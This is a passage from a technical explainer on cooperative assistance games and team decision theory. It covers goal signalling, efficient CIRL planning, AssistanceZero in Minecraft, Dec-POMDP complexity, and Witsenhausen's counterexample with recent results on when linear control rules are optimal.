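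|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Tea and coffee still equally likely | 0.50 |
| Right | Right | Tea and coffee still equally likely | 0.40 |
| Left | Right | Certain | 0.95 |
| Right | Left | Certain | 0.95 |

Under the first rule, the robot has to guess and is right half the time. Under the third, it always serves the right drink, and the human incurs a penalty of 0.1 in half of all cases, for an average of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The fourth rule reverses the meanings and is just as good, so a real pair would have to agree on which of the two to use.

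Reaching left gives the robot no information in the first row and complete information in the third, even though the movement is the same. The information an action gives depends on what the human would have done if she had wanted something else, so the coordinator can't evaluate her actions one at a time and has to choose a whole rule.

Signalling helps more when the robot is less sure which drink she wants. If the less likely drink has probability $q$, the expected payoff is $1 - q$ when the robot guesses and $1 - 0.1q$ when she reaches right only for that drink. The signal raises the expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.95 when the two drinks are equally likely, but only from 0.90 to 0.99 when the robot is already 90% sure she wants tea.

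### Too many rules

The hidden state is small, but the number of choices is not. A rule assigns one of $|A^H|$ actions to each of $|\Theta|$ goals, and the coordinator must also pick an action for the robot, so at each step it has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

options. The tea-and-coffee game has only four rules for the human, but with 10 goals and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5$, or about 49 million, options at every step. Standard POMDP methods slow down badly as the number of actions grows.

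Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the human's rules. Exact POMDP methods work backward from the end of the game and build up plans. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot consists of an action $a^R$ and a continuation $v(a^H)$ for each action the human might take. Once the plan is fixed, a human who knows her goal can work out what each of her actions will lead to, and her best action for one goal doesn't depend on what she would do for another. The payoff of the plan in state $s$ with goal $\theta$ is then

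$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

Rewards here depend on states rather than actions. Taking the maximum separately for each goal gives the best rule for the human. This cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ without losing optimality.

In the tea-and-coffee game, the robot has four plans, since it can serve either drink after each reach. The older method evaluates all 16 pairings of these plans with the human's four rules, while the newer one evaluates only the four plans. For example, suppose the robot plans to serve tea after a left reach and coffee after a right one. A human who wants coffee gets 0 for reaching left and 0.9 for reaching right, so they reach right. A human who wants tea gets 1 for reaching left and −0.1 for reaching right, so they reach left.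 Together, these two choices make up the third rule in the table.

Malik and colleagues assume that the human knows the robot's plan and chooses according to the value of each action under it, but she can make mistakes. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of error, she takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. With $\beta = 3$, the human in the example would reach the wrong way about 4% of the time when she wants tea and 6% when she wants coffee, and the expected payoff would fall from 0.95 to about 0.90.

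They tested the method on a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare ingredients together, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, the times to find the optimal robot policy were:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

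With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times faster. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more, because it gives both players more actions. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

### What remains hard

The modified update removes the human's rules from the search but leaves the robot's plans in it. Even if the human acts once and the robot responds once, a plan must specify a response to each of her possible actions, so there are $|A^R|^{|A^H|}$ plans.

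Suppose a drinks machine can make a thousand drinks and has ten buttons, with no penalty for pressing any of them. The best joint policy assigns ten drinks to the buttons so that as many users as possible find one they like. There are $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ ways to assign the drinks, and choosing a small menu that pleases the most people is NP-hard.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that when a one-round game of this kind is repeated many times, an efficient algorithm can secure a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best joint policy's reward, apart from a loss that becomes negligible per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

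The problem is still much easier than a general Dec-POMDP when only the goal is hidden. A rule for the human has just $|\Theta|$ entries, so a computer can try the rules one at a time, following each to the end of the game and reusing the same memory for the next. This puts the problem in PSPACE for games with short horizons.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Methods that keep an exact belief over goals need a probability for each one, which is infeasible when the goal is a whole building because there are too many possible buildings. In the test game of *AssistanceZero*, a human in a simplified version of Minecraft builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. Each correct placement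 or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

The paper first fixes a model of how the human plays, which makes the game an ordinary POMDP for the assistant, with the human as part of the environment. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly, probably because it had to learn to predict the house and act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy score. Early in training, most of its placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

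AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the system that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the goal and the human's next action, which the search needs to simulate what will happen. It predicts the goal by giving a separate probability for each block type at each location. This takes 11,000 numbers instead of the $10^{400}$ that a full belief would require, but it can't express how one block depends on another.

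The table shows results for houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated human who imitates recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference to the result, so the network had learned to act well without it.

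The choice of human model mattered too. Models that maximized reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions with five players predicted actions well but finished too little of the house. The best compromise used search to improve on the imitated behavior. An assistant trained with this model cut its human partner's actions from 245 to 179, while one trained to imitate an expert human assistant cut them only to 241.

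Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the others.

These results show that an assistant can find a good response to a given human in a very large game, but not that the pair has found the best joint policy, because the human model stays fixed during training. If the model in the tea-and-coffee game always reached left, the assistant's best response would earn 0.5, and more training wouldn't raise that to 0.95. Some of the recorded players had an assistant, so the human model can pick up any signals they used, but training won't produce better ones.

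### When signals are free

A more recent method quickly computes an optimal pair of policies for the user and the robot, but only for some games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a robot that assumes the user ignores it. They compute the user's best response to a slightly noisy version of that robot, then the robot's best response to that user. If the user's actions then differ for each goal, and signalling the goal loses no reward, the resulting pair is optimal. Given the values for known goals, the running time grows in proportion to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$.

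In one example, a user and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot thinks A has probability 0.2 and the user places a block at the side. If the robot assumes the user ignores it when choosing her move, it reasons that she would always do this for A and half the time for B, so its belief in A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. It then puts its block on top and completes B. A user who wants A can't prevent this, since placing her block on top would also be evidence for B.

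A robot does better if it expects the user to take the robot's reasoning into account. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, which would leave no doubt. The robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean A, whatever it believed before, so the user can always get the shape she wants. Signalling B this way has no downside, because both orders are equally good for building it.

The tea-and-coffee game fails this test because a user who wants coffee loses 0.1 by signalling it. Removing the penalty for both reaches wouldn't help, because a user who ignored the robot would then have no reason to prefer either side for either drink, and the method needs such a difference in preference to build on. For assistance games in general, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that planning over beliefs is still too slow to do while the robot is running.

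### When the assistant also has private observations

If only the robot can see whether the milk has gone off, the coordinator also needs a rule for the robot, with an action for each thing it might have seen, and a belief that covers both the milk and the drink. One extra fact is manageable, but a robot that receives a new private reading at every step soon has a long history that the human doesn't know.

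With 100 world states and 10 goals, the coordinator had 1,000 hidden possibilities. If the assistant also gets one private yes-or-no reading per step, there are about a million after ten steps, and if the human gets such readings too, there are about a billion. The number of possible rules grows even faster, as the number of policies does in any Dec-POMDP. The coordinator still faces a POMDP, but an enormous one. If the players have no information in common, the coordinator never learns anything and has to fix the entire joint policy in advance. Sinha and colleagues note that the common information this method relies on is not always available.

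As with redundant observations in the off-switch game, the assistant can have any number of sensors without causing this difficulty, as long as the human sees their readings too. Emmons and colleagues say that such an assistant has no private information.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) studies longer chains of this kind, in which each member knows everything the member below knows. One example is a line of self-driving vehicles in which each passes its data to the one behind. A planner can choose the least-informed member's action first and then the next member's action separately for each history, instead of comparing whole rules. This makes each planning step exponentially faster, much as Malik and colleagues' update did for the human's goal.

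Another remedy is for the players to share their observations after a delay. If everyone reports one step later, older observations become common information and the coordinator has to track only the latest ones. But the players still have to act on their latest observations before sharing them, which is a one-shot team problem. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) uses this to prove that finding the best joint policy for two agents remains NP-hard with a one-step delay.

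The players might also choose what to report, with a penalty for communicating. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) shows that planning both the reports and the actions is intractable in general. For several kinds of problem in which agents know whatever the agents who influenced their observations knew, it gives algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

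The table compares these cases for games whose horizon is shorter than the number of states. The problem in the third row is PSPACE-hard because it includes every single-agent POMDP as a game in which the assistant has only one possible action.

| Who holds private information | What the coordinator is unsure of | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | P-complete |
| Only the human, about her goal | The goal | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
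| Only the human, about her goal and the world | The goal, the world and her history | PSPACE-hard |
| Both, but they share it one step later | The goal, the world and the latest observations | NP-hard even for one step |
| Both, and they never share it | The goal, the world and both histories | NEXP-complete |

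## Witsenhausen's counterexample: actions that carry information

In the tea-and-coffee game, reaching right lowers the human's payoff by 0.1 and achieves nothing by itself. She does it because the robot will see it. Hans Witsenhausen found in 1968 that actions can also carry information in a problem with no private goals, where two controllers only have to correct a position. His example disproved what control engineers believed about the form of the solution to such problems. Nobody has written down the best joint policy for his example, and a 2026 proof shows that for the usual settings no ordinary formula can express it.

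### The problem

Suppose a machine part is out of position. The day shift knows exactly how far out it is and can move it, but moving it takes effort. The night shift can move it without effort, but has only a noisy gauge and no record of what the day shift saw or did. Both want the part to end up in the right position without too much effort.

1. Chance draws the initial state $X_0$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
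2. The first controller sees $X_0$ and chooses $U_1 = \gamma_1(X_0)$, which moves the state to $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$.
3. The second controller sees $Y = X_1 + N$, where the noise $N$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of $X_0$. It chooses $U_2 = \gamma_2(Y)$.
4. The state ends at $X_2 = X_1 - U_2$.

The team minimizes $k^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[X_2^2]$, where $k > 0$ sets the weight on the first controller's effort. If the second controller knew $X_0$, the minimum would be zero, because the first controller could leave the state alone and the second could subtract it exactly.

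Write $f(x) = x + \gamma_1(x)$ for the place where the first controller leaves the state, and $g(y) = \gamma_2(y)$. The expected cost is then

$$J(f, g) = k^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X_0) - X_0)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(X_0) - g(f(X_0) + N))^2\right].$$

The second term is the error in guessing $X_1$ from a noisy reading. The second controller's best response is therefore the conditional mean, $g(y) = \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid Y = y]$, which leaves the team only $f$ to choose.

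### Two linear rules that cost 0.96

When a single controller remembers everything, the best rule for a linear system with a quadratic cost and normal noise is linear. This led naturally to the conjecture that linear rules stay optimal when several controllers divide the work (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014, *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*).

Researchers usually study the case $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate a state with variance 25 through noise with variance 1, and the error is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first controller cancels the state completely, the effort costs 0.04 × 25 = 1. A linear rule $f(x) = \lambda x$ lies between these extremes and costs

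$$J(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{25\lambda^2}{1 + 25\lambda^2}.$$

*Review of The Witsenhausen Problem* (Ho, 2008) gives Witsenhausen's formula for the best linear rule when $k\sigma = 1$ and $k$ is below 1/2. The multiplier is $\lambda = \tfrac12\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4k^2}\right)$ and the cost is $1 - k^2$. Here, $\lambda = 0.958$ and the cost is 0.96. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that taking the square root with a minus sign gives a second rule with exactly the same cost, so the first controller can do equally well by shrinking the state by about 4% or by about 96%.

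Neither controller can improve on such a pair alone. If $f$ is linear, $X_1$ and $Y$ are jointly normal, so the conditional mean is a linear function of $y$. If the second controller uses $g(y) = \mu y$, then for each $x$ the first controller minimizes

$$k^2(f - x)^2 + (1-\mu)^2 f^2 + \mu^2,$$

which gives $f = \dfrac{k^2}{k^2 + (1-\mu)^2}\,x$. With $\mu = 0.958$, the multiplier is again 0.958. The linear pair is person-by-person optimal, and a team that looked only for improvements by one member would stop there.

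### Pushing the state to two points

Witsenhausen's alternative was to move every positive state to $\sigma$ and every negative state to $-\sigma$. A state $x$ then moves a distance of $|\sigma - |x||$, so the effort costs

$$k^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\sigma - |X_0|)^2\right] = k^2\left(\sigma^2 - 2\sigma\,\mathbb{E}|X_0| + \sigma^2\right) = 2k^2\sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\right),$$

because the average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. With $k\sigma = 1$, this is 2 × (1 − 0.7979) = 0.4042.

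The second controller knows that the state is 5 or −5 and only has to tell which. The gauge indicates the wrong one only if it is off by more than 5 standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. The best response is $g(y) = \sigma\tanh(\sigma y)$, which is almost exactly 5 or −5 unless the reading is close to zero. The remaining error adds only about 0.00002, so the total cost is still about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear pair.

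Zhu and Başar find that the best two-point rule puts the points close to ±4 rather than at ±σ and has a cost of about 0.365.

### More steps, slightly sloped

With more levels, the first controller doesn't have to move the state as far. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) reports a rule with seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, and a cost of 0.1712. If the first controller moves each state to the nearest level, its effort accounts for about 0.13 of that cost. The levels are more than six standard deviations of noise apart, so the second controller usually identifies the right one, and its mistakes account for the other 0.04.

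| What the first controller does | Effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Shrinks it by 4% | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Shrinks it by 96% | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Moves it to 5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Moves it to one of seven levels | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.171 |

Rules with slightly sloped steps do a little better. Suppose a state lies at distance $d$ from its level, and the first controller moves it most of the way, leaving it $\varepsilon d$ short. The effort costs $k^2(1-\varepsilon)^2d^2$, and the second controller, who still guesses the level, is off by $\varepsilon d$. The sum is smallest at

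$$\varepsilon = \frac{k^2}{1 + k^2},$$

or about 0.04 when $k = 0.2$. This saves about 4% of the cost of effort, enough to lower the total from 0.171 to roughly 0.166. The formula also makes the steps steeper as effort becomes more expensive, as Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, observe in numerical solutions.

By 2001, computer searches had reduced the cost to 0.1673. Ho wrote in 2008 that researchers believed no further improvement was possible, but later searches found small improvements. Mehmetoglu and colleagues' method starts by assigning states to steps at random, and new steps appear as it gradually removes the randomness. Their best rule has five sloped steps on each side of zero and a cost of 0.16692291, which improved on the previous record only in the sixth decimal place. Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained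 Control Problems* (2019) improved on another algorithm, which by then held the best-known results.

### Control and message at once

The first controller's action changes both the state and what the second controller can learn from the gauge. When the first controller rounds the state to a level, the second can recognize that level despite the noise.

An information structure is *nonclassical* if one member's action affects what a later member sees and the later member doesn't know what the first one knew. Radner's theorem doesn't cover teams with this structure. The theorem also requires a convex cost, and here the cost isn't convex even among linear rules. The two best linear rules each have a cost of 0.96. Their average, $f(x) = x/2$, has a cost of 1.11 even if the second controller responds as well as possible, whereas a convex cost would be at most 0.96 there.

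Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, locate the source of this more precisely. They describe the first controller's choice by the distribution $Q$ of the state it leaves behind. If $P$ is the distribution of $X_0$, the team minimizes

$$k^2\,W_2^2(P, Q) + \text{mmse}(Q).$$

The first term is the least effort needed to turn $P$ into $Q$, where $W_2^2$ is the average squared distance that the states have to move, and it is convex in $Q$. The second term is the smallest possible average squared error in guessing a draw from $Q$ through the noise. It is concave in $Q$, so mixing two distributions can raise the error above the weighted average of their separate errors but never lowers it below that average. For example, the second controller makes no error if the state is always 1 or always −1, but its average squared error is about 0.45 if the state is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

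Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution takes the least effort to reach from a normal $X_0$, but it is also the hardest to estimate. A linear rule keeps the state normal, so for a given variance it minimizes effort but makes the second controller's estimation problem as hard as possible. The best rule balances effort against the difficulty of estimation.

### When linear rules are optimal again

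Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are optimal for teams with quadratic costs, normal noise and *partially nested* information, which means that each member knows everything known to anyone whose actions affect their observation. Each member can therefore work out those actions from the policies and subtract their effect from the observation. The remainder doesn't depend on anyone's actions, so the team is equivalent to a static one and Radner's theorem applies.

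Witsenhausen's problem fails this test because the second controller's reading depends on $U_1$ but doesn't reveal $X_0$. A night shift with access to the day shift's logbook would pass it. An assistance game also fails it if only the human knows the goal and her actions affect what the assistant sees.

Sometimes a different cost function is enough to make linear rules optimal. The square $(X_1 - U_2)^2$ contains the product $X_1U_2$, in which both controllers' decisions appear. Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that for a family of problems that includes Witsenhausen's, linear rules are optimal whenever the cost has no such product. For example, suppose the second controller has to guess the original state $X_0$ from the same noisy reading, and the first controller pays for the size of $X_1$:

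$$k^2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[(X_0 - U_2)^2].$$

The information is as nonclassical as before. But Shannon's theory of communication implies that if the average of $X_1^2$ is $S$, no rule, linear or nonlinear, can bring the mean squared error in guessing $X_0$ below $\sigma^2/(1+S)$. The linear rule $X_1 = (\sqrt{S}/\sigma)X_0$ reaches this limit. In Witsenhausen's problem, the second controller must guess $X_1$ instead, so the first controller can choose a target that is easy to guess.

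Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, discuss whether a communication channel between the controllers would remove the problem. Linear rules are optimal if the channel is extremely fast and perfectly reliable. With a noisy channel of any fixed quality, nonlinear rules can still beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, because a linear message mostly conveys the rough size of the state, which the second controller can already estimate from its own measurement.

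Linear rules are also optimal if the team judges a rule by its worst case instead of its average. The control theorist John Doyle therefore asked whether the counterexample matters. Grover and colleagues reply that a worst-case design has to allow for the most damaging combination of state and noise. Engineers usually have some idea of how large both will be, so a design this cautious can perform needlessly badly.

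### How much is at stake, and how hard it is to find

Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that rules with many levels can outperform the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. If $k$ shrinks and $\sigma$ grows so that $k\sigma$ stays at 1, the best linear cost is $1 - k^2$, which approaches 1. With levels a distance $D$ apart, states are spread almost evenly between them, so effort adds about $k^2D^2/12$ to the cost. The error rate falls roughly like $e^{-D^2/8}$ as $D$ grows, so a modest increase in spacing keeps errors negligible. The effort term and the total cost then both go to zero with $k$.

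In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, $k$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 500. The best linear rule has a cost of nearly 1. A rule with evenly spaced levels 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089, less than a thousandth as much. Grover and colleagues prove that no rule can have a cost below 0.00032 in this case, so this rule's cost is less than three times the optimum.

They show that for every $k$ and $\sigma$, the cost of rules with regularly spaced levels is within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost, and their numerical calculations put this factor below 8. The lower bound on the lowest possible cost holds because the noise is occasionally large enough to make the second controller misjudge the state, unless the first controller uses a lot of effort to move states far apart. A factor of 8 is loose, but for the best linear rule no finite factor holds across all $k$ and $\sigma$.

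Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that the discrete version is NP-complete, but Grover and colleagues point out that the proof allows $X_0$ and $N$ to have distributions other than the normal one. If such distributions are allowed, the continuous problem is also hard, since a polynomial-time method for it would show that P equals NP. The proof does not cover Witsenhausen's original problem with normal distributions. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) extends the study of the discrete version to approximate solutions.

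### The exact boundary

Witsenhausen's example showed that linear rules fail for some values of $k$ and $\sigma$, and it took until 2026 to find out exactly which. Wu and Verdú had shown that they fail for every $k$ below 0.564 if $\sigma$ is large enough. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove that the best rules are linear exactly when $k$ is at least

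$$k_c(\sigma) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0 < \sigma \leq \tfrac12, \\[4pt] (2 - q)\sqrt{1 - q^2} & \text{if } \sigma > \tfrac12, \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$\sigma^2 q(2 - q)(1 + q)^2 = 1.$$

For $\sigma = 5$, the second equation gives $q \approx 0.0194$, so $k_c \approx 1.98$. The standard case has $k = 0.2$, far below $k_c$.

| $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
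|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_c(\sigma)$ | 0 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 1.995 |

As $\sigma$ grows, the boundary approaches 2. On and above it, the best pair of rules is essentially unique. The first controller multiplies the state by a constant $\alpha$, and the second multiplies its reading by $1 - 1/(1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2)$. The constant is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

$$k^2(1 - \alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2)^2}.$$

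For $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 2$, $\alpha$ is about 0.9996, so the first controller changes the state by less than 0.05%. The linear rule is optimal here only because effort is penalized so heavily that the first controller does almost nothing.

The proof that linear rules fail below the boundary uses very rare states. It starts with the rule $f(x) = \alpha x$ and changes it only for states above some huge value $T$, moving them all to the single point $cT$, where $c$ is slightly more than 1. The second controller now takes any reading near $cT$ to mean that the state is exactly $cT$.

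Nearly all states above $T$ lie close to $T$. Under the linear rule, such a state costs the team about $k^2(1-\alpha)T^2$. Under the new rule it costs about $k^2(c-1)^2T^2$, because the second controller almost always gets it right. The change therefore pays if $c - 1 < \sqrt{1-\alpha}$, as long as ordinary states hardly ever produce a reading near $cT$. Comparing how fast the two probabilities fall as $T$ grows shows that this requires $c > \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$. A suitable $c$ exists unless

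$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1/\sigma^2} \;\geq\; 1 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}.$$

For $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 1$, the left side is about 1.018 and the right side about 1.039, so the linear rule isn't optimal. For $k = 2$, the left side is slightly larger.

Lu and Li then prove the converse. They compare the linear rule with every other distribution the first controller could produce, and show that when the inequality holds, the gain in estimation never makes up for the added cost. Combining the inequality with the equation for $\alpha$ gives the formula for $k_c$.

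This result corrects two earlier conclusions from numerical work. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* treats linear rules as optimal at $k = 1$, $\sigma = 5$, and its search found linear rules there. Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that linear rules are never optimal when the variance of the state is ten times that of the noise. By Lu and Li's formula, linear rules are optimal in that case when $k$ is at least about 1.95.

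Searches can miss an improvement that depends on states many standard deviations from zero. Lu and Li ran their own search at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$. It found a rule better than the best linear one at 39 of the 106 points below the boundary and at none of the 86 others. A better nonlinear rule also exists at the remaining 67 points below the boundary, but the search didn't find it.

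### What "tame" means

Lu and Li prove that, below the boundary, no optimal rule for the first controller is *tame*. A function is tame if it can be defined in a mathematical system where every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms are tame, and so is any function made by joining finitely many pieces of them. The sine function on the entire real line is not tame, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points.

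A tame function can't go up and down forever, so if it is bounded, it must approach a limit. Lu and Li apply this to the ratio $f(x)/x$, which stays bounded for an optimal rule. They had already shown that this ratio could only approach values of $\alpha$ that satisfy both the equation and the inequality above. Below the boundary no such value exists, so the ratio keeps fluctuating as $x$ goes to plus or minus infinity. An endless staircase with equal steps wouldn't behave this way, because its ratio would approach 1. The optimal rule must keep deviating from a straight line by amounts that grow in proportion to the state.

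Wu and Verdú disproved the popular conjecture that the best rule consists of straight segments. They showed that an optimal $f$ is strictly increasing and that a smooth function recovers $x$ from $f(x)$, which rules out straight segments. Lu and Li's later theorem also rules out curved pieces, as long as there are finitely many of them and each is tame. Every rule found by computer has finitely many pieces, so none is exactly optimal.

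An explicit solution could still exist in a weaker sense, as an infinite series, a procedure that computes each step from the previous one, or a formula with a function such as the sine. For example, $x + 0.1x\sin(\ln x)$ is a short formula for positive $x$, but its ratio to $x$ does not converge as $x$ grows. An algorithm that computes the optimal rule to any accuracy would also count as a solution for most purposes.

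The theorem does not show how much a team loses by using a tame rule. Wu and Verdú showed that rules made of flat or straight pieces can come as close to the optimal cost as desired. Lu and Li expect numerical approximation to remain the most practical approach below the boundary.

### Longer chains of controllers

Zhu and Başar study chains of more than two controllers that act in turn. The first sees the state exactly. Each later one sees a noisy reading of the state its predecessor left, and doesn't know what the earlier controllers saw. A controller in the middle of the chain has to use the same action to respond to its predecessor's signal and to send one to its successor.

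Zhu and Başar require every controller except the last to use a linear rule, which makes the problem much simpler. If controller $i$ moves the state by $-a_i$ times its reading, the variance of the state changes from $P_{i-1}$ to

$$P_i = (1 - a_i)^2 P_{i-1} + a_i^2 R_{i-1},$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the variance of the noise in that reading. (The first controller's reading has no noise.) Everything that later controllers need to know about the earlier rules is contained in this one number, so a computer can find the best $a_i$ by working backward from the end of the chain. The last controller may use any rule, but its best response is linear as well.

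With three controllers and the standard parameter values ($k = 0.2$ for the first two, an initial variance of 25 and a noise variance of 1), the cost has three local minima.

| Strategy | First controller's effort | Second controller's effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: both reduce the state | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.492 | 0.901 |
| Cancel: the first does nearly everything | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
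| Defer: both leave it to the last | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

A search that makes small improvements ends at the minimum nearest its starting point. The ranking of the three strategies is also sensitive to the problem's parameters. Relaying has the lowest cost only when the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range cancelling has the lowest cost, and above it deferring does. At either end of the range, the best linear rules change abruptly from one strategy to another. Doubling the noise variance in the second controller's reading raises the cost of relaying to 0.999, which is higher than the team's cost when the first two controllers do nothing.

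Zhu and Başar prove that for a chain of any fixed length, linear signalling becomes useless as the initial variance grows, provided the team's objective penalizes only effort and the final error. The loss under the best linear strategy then approaches the loss from leaving everything to the last controller.

Nonlinear rules are much better here too. If the second of the three controllers does nothing, the other two face Witsenhausen's original problem. Moving the state to one of two points near ±4 then gives a cost of 0.365, and Mehmetoglu and colleagues' sloped steps give 0.167. It is not known how much an active second controller could improve on 0.167.

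## Signalling through actions in assistance games

Witsenhausen's first controller rounds a continuous state to a few levels so that its partner can tell the levels apart. In the paperclip-and-staple game from the first section, the human does much the same with her preferences. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1. Her own two items are worth at most 2, so they matter mainly for their effect on the robot's choice.

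### Three messages for a continuous preference

Suppose the robot follows her lead:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

Her best choice is the row with the highest total. The first two rows are equal at $\theta = 41/92 \approx 0.446$ and the last two at $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$, so she makes one of each between those values. The robot has no reason to change its policy either. After two staples, $\theta$ averages 0.22, so ninety staples are worth 70 and fifty of each only 50. After one of each, it averages 1/2, and fifty of each is best, as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair as the optimal equilibrium. Its expected payoff is

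$$2\int_0^{41/92} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta + \frac{10}{92}\times 51 \approx 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27.$$

A human acting as if she were alone would make two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. The table compares several policies, each with the robot's best response.

| When the human makes one of each | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Only at exactly $\theta = 1/2$ (acts as if alone) | 69.00 |
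| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| Between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| Robot knows $\theta$, so no signal is necessary | 69.28 |

A *quantiser* sorts a continuous quantity into a few bins. Here three bins achieve about 98% of what the pair could gain if the robot knew $\theta$ exactly, because the robot can respond in only three ways. The position of the boundaries matters more than the number of bins. With boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, the human uses all three messages, but the pair does worse than if she had ignored the robot.

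At $\theta = 0.49$, a human who makes one of each lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. This works only if the robot responds by making fifty of each. A human who acts as if alone almost never makes one of each, so a robot could respond to it with ninety staples and hardly ever lose anything. She would then have no reason to start making one of each, and the pair's expected value would stay at 69.

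### Demonstrations that teach

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator acts as if alone, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert". In the paperclip game, this assumption undermines itself, because when the robot plays its best response to an expert demonstrator, the human's best response to the robot is to act differently from that expert.

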